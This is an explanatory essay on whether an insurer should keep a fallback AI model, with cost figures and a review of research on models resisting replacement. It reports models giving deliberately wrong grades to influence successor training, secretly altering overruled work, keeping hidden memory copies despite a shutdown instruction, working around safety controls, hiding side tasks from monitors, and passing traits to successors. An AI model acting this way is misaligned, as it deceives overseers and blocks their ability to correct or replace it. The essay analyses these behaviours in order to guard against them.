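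An AI system used as an automatic grader could influence its replacement more subtly, by giving wrong grades. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt added that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse in such cases, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 86 percent of the time. When the prompt said that a "yes" would have that effect instead, it answered wrongly 17 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74 percent of the time in the first case and 3 percent in the second.

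An insurer that tells its grader "a failing mark means we replace the current model" might see something similar, although the experiment didn't test that case. Lynch and colleagues picked topics that Claude models tend to care about, and replacing a claims system may not be one of them. Ordinary favoritism seems small by comparison. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the model rated work less than 0.2 points higher out of 10 when researchers labeled it as Claude's.

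A stricter definition of the right answer cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 percent, but the model declined to give a usable answer in most cases. The insurer can define a wrong settlement precisely, keep the purpose of the grades out of the prompt, and have its handlers regrade a sample. These steps cost little and also catch innocent mistakes.

Lynch and colleagues also looked for secret interference. In one scenario, an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and ten other models never did. But with 20 runs each, a model that did this 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of showing no cases.

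In a separate scenario, an operator told Gemini to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it kept a hidden copy of its memory files. Both scenarios were artificial. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them around particular models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned a possible test in 12 of the 20 research runs. The results show that such conduct is possible, but the insurer can't use them to estimate how often it will occur.

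### Users who want to keep the old model

A model can also become hard to replace because people like it. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying customers. The protests delayed the model's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 13, 2026, and OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice.

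Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work, such as through prompts and routines built around its behavior, and 27 percent described emotional attachment. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English on X, so these percentages describe the protest rather than ChatGPT users in general.

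Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Wu concludes that a newer version does not necessarily replace the old one effectively for the people who used it. Handlers who have learned to work with an insurer's first model could therefore resist a second one, even if it passed every accuracy test.

OpenAI responded by changing the replacement as well as delaying it. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over tone. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again before the February retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI also gives organizations temporary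 access to some older models while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

All of this could happen without GPT-4o having a goal. But users liked some of the traits that OpenAI wanted to fix. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update for being too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

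The insurer could face a more ordinary version of this. A system that pays doubtful claims too readily would be popular with brokers and policyholders, who would complain about a stricter replacement. If the errors cost $0.3 million a month and complaints delayed the switch by six months, the delay would cost $1.8 million. With the original readiness of 0.8, the yearly benefit would fall from $0.8 million to about $0.66 million, which still covers the upkeep. A ban would not allow such a delay, however attached people were to the system.

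### A fallback from the same family

Models from different companies often make the same ordinary mistakes. A shared tendency to misbehave is more dangerous, because the insurer would be switching models to get away from that tendency.

Models from one company usually share training methods and much of their data. Anthropic now thinks that the blackmail in its 2025 tests came mainly from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. Almost all of that later training was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Any other Anthropic model with the same gap in its training could have had the same fault.

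A more surprising route is subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of a particular animal, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on those lists. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's preference, even though the lists never mentioned the animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that later researchers also found it in a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

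The 2026 paper ties the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. If that is right, a fallback that its developer trained in full may be at less risk. But a company that customizes its own fallback may well use LoRA because it is cheap.

The insurer might create this problem by accident. The obvious material for fine-tuning a fallback model is the archive of settled claims, and after a few years the incumbent will have settled most of them. A fallback trained on those claims would learn the incumbent's ordinary errors, even if it came from a different model family. If the two shared a base model, the fallback might also pick up traits that no reviewer could see in the claims. The insurer should therefore train the fallback on claims that its handlers settled without AI.

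Asking the incumbent to choose its own successor is also risky. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave five models different descriptions of what they were. With no description, they approved an identical substitute 47 percent of the time and an unrelated one 58 percent of the time. When described as something that could exist in several copies, they approved an identical substitute 74 to 95 percent of the time and an unrelated one 13 to 52 percent of the time. A system with that preference would steer the insurer toward the fallback most likely to share its faults.

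A model's family is still only a rough guide to its behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in more than half of its runs, but Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. GPT-5.2 reversed its upgrade advice three times as often as GPT-5.1. The 2025 blackmail results involved models from many companies, so buying from a rival does not guarantee different behavior.

### When readiness falls to 0.4

Suppose the insurer's fallback comes from the same family as the incumbent and was trained on the incumbent's settlements. The fallback works eight times in ten after an outage or a ban on the incumbent alone, but only four times in ten after misbehavior by the incumbent. If misbehavior were the only trigger, the yearly benefit would be 0.1 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $0.4 million. That is $0.1 million less than the upkeep, so the finance director would seem to have a good case for dropping the option.

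But bans, outages or retirements will trigger some forced replacements. If misbehavior triggers a share *m* of them, average readiness is 0.8 − 0.4*m*, and the option breaks even when *m* is three-quarters. Dropping this fallback makes sense only if the director believes misbehavior will trigger at least three in four forced replacements.

The insurer could also make the fallback more independent. Suppose it spends another $0.1 million a year to build the fallback on a different base model, train it only on the handlers' own settlements, have the handlers and a third company's model grade it, and keep the incumbent away from the switching code. Readiness after misbehavior then rises to 0.7.

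| Share of triggers that are misbehavior | Yearly gain, present fallback | Yearly gain, more independent fallback | Yearly gain, no fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.30 million | $0.20 million | 0 |
| A quarter | $0.20 million | $0.18 million | 0 |
| Half | $0.10 million | $0.15 million | 0 |
| All | −$0.10 million | $0.10 million | 0 |

With these figures, independence is worth buying once misbehavior causes more than a third of triggers, and dropping the option is never best. Both results depend on the price of independence. If it cost an extra $0.25 million and misbehavior caused every trigger, both fallbacks would lose money and the director would be right to drop the option. But some parts of independence, such as choosing different training examples or not letting the incumbent grade the drill, cost almost nothing and would be worth doing even if misbehavior caused one trigger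 in twenty.

### More valuable, or impossible to price?

One view is that ordinary pricing undervalues the option because it uses the same $10 million saving for every trigger. An insurer with no replacement may keep using a system it knows is faulty, and the losses would grow each month. If a working fallback saved $20 million in such a case, the yearly benefit would again be $0.8 million, even with readiness of 0.4.

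The system's influence can also hide the need for the option. If serious faults appear in its own reports once every 20 years but actually occur once every 10, the director will value the fallback at half what it could be worth. Tran makes a similar point about institutions: apparent success may only mean that contrary evidence never reached the people deciding. But a fallback doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices. If the insurer's handlers could raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 by checking a random sample of settlements, then with readiness of 0.8 the yearly benefit would rise by $0.32 million. It may therefore be better to pay for independent checks before paying for a faster switch.

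The opposing view is that the evidence from deployed systems is too thin to support any such adjustment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a series of tasks learned that their next step would shut them down. Some got around the shutdown and kept answering questions. But most of the results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Migliarini and colleagues mention a further objection, that conflicting instructions may have caused the behavior.

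Records of actual use are consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety controls during internal use, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Published accounts of the Pentagon's seven-month removal of Claude describe no resistance by the model, although much of that work was classified.

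But monitoring can miss things. According to the same system card, the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after a series of real incidents in cybersecurity tests. In those incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A system like that could get in the way of its replacement even without a wish to survive, because it could treat a switching drill as an obstacle to finishing its claims.

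The skeptics are right about the price, because no experiment supplies a number that the insurer could use in place of 0.4, and a rate from a scenario built to provoke failures would be worse than an acknowledged guess. But using a readiness of 0.8 for every trigger assumes that the incumbent has no influence at all, and thin evidence is a poor reason to assume that. The insurer can test part of that assumption in its next drill by having the fallback handle the claims that the incumbent settled wrongly and keeping the incumbent out of the grading.
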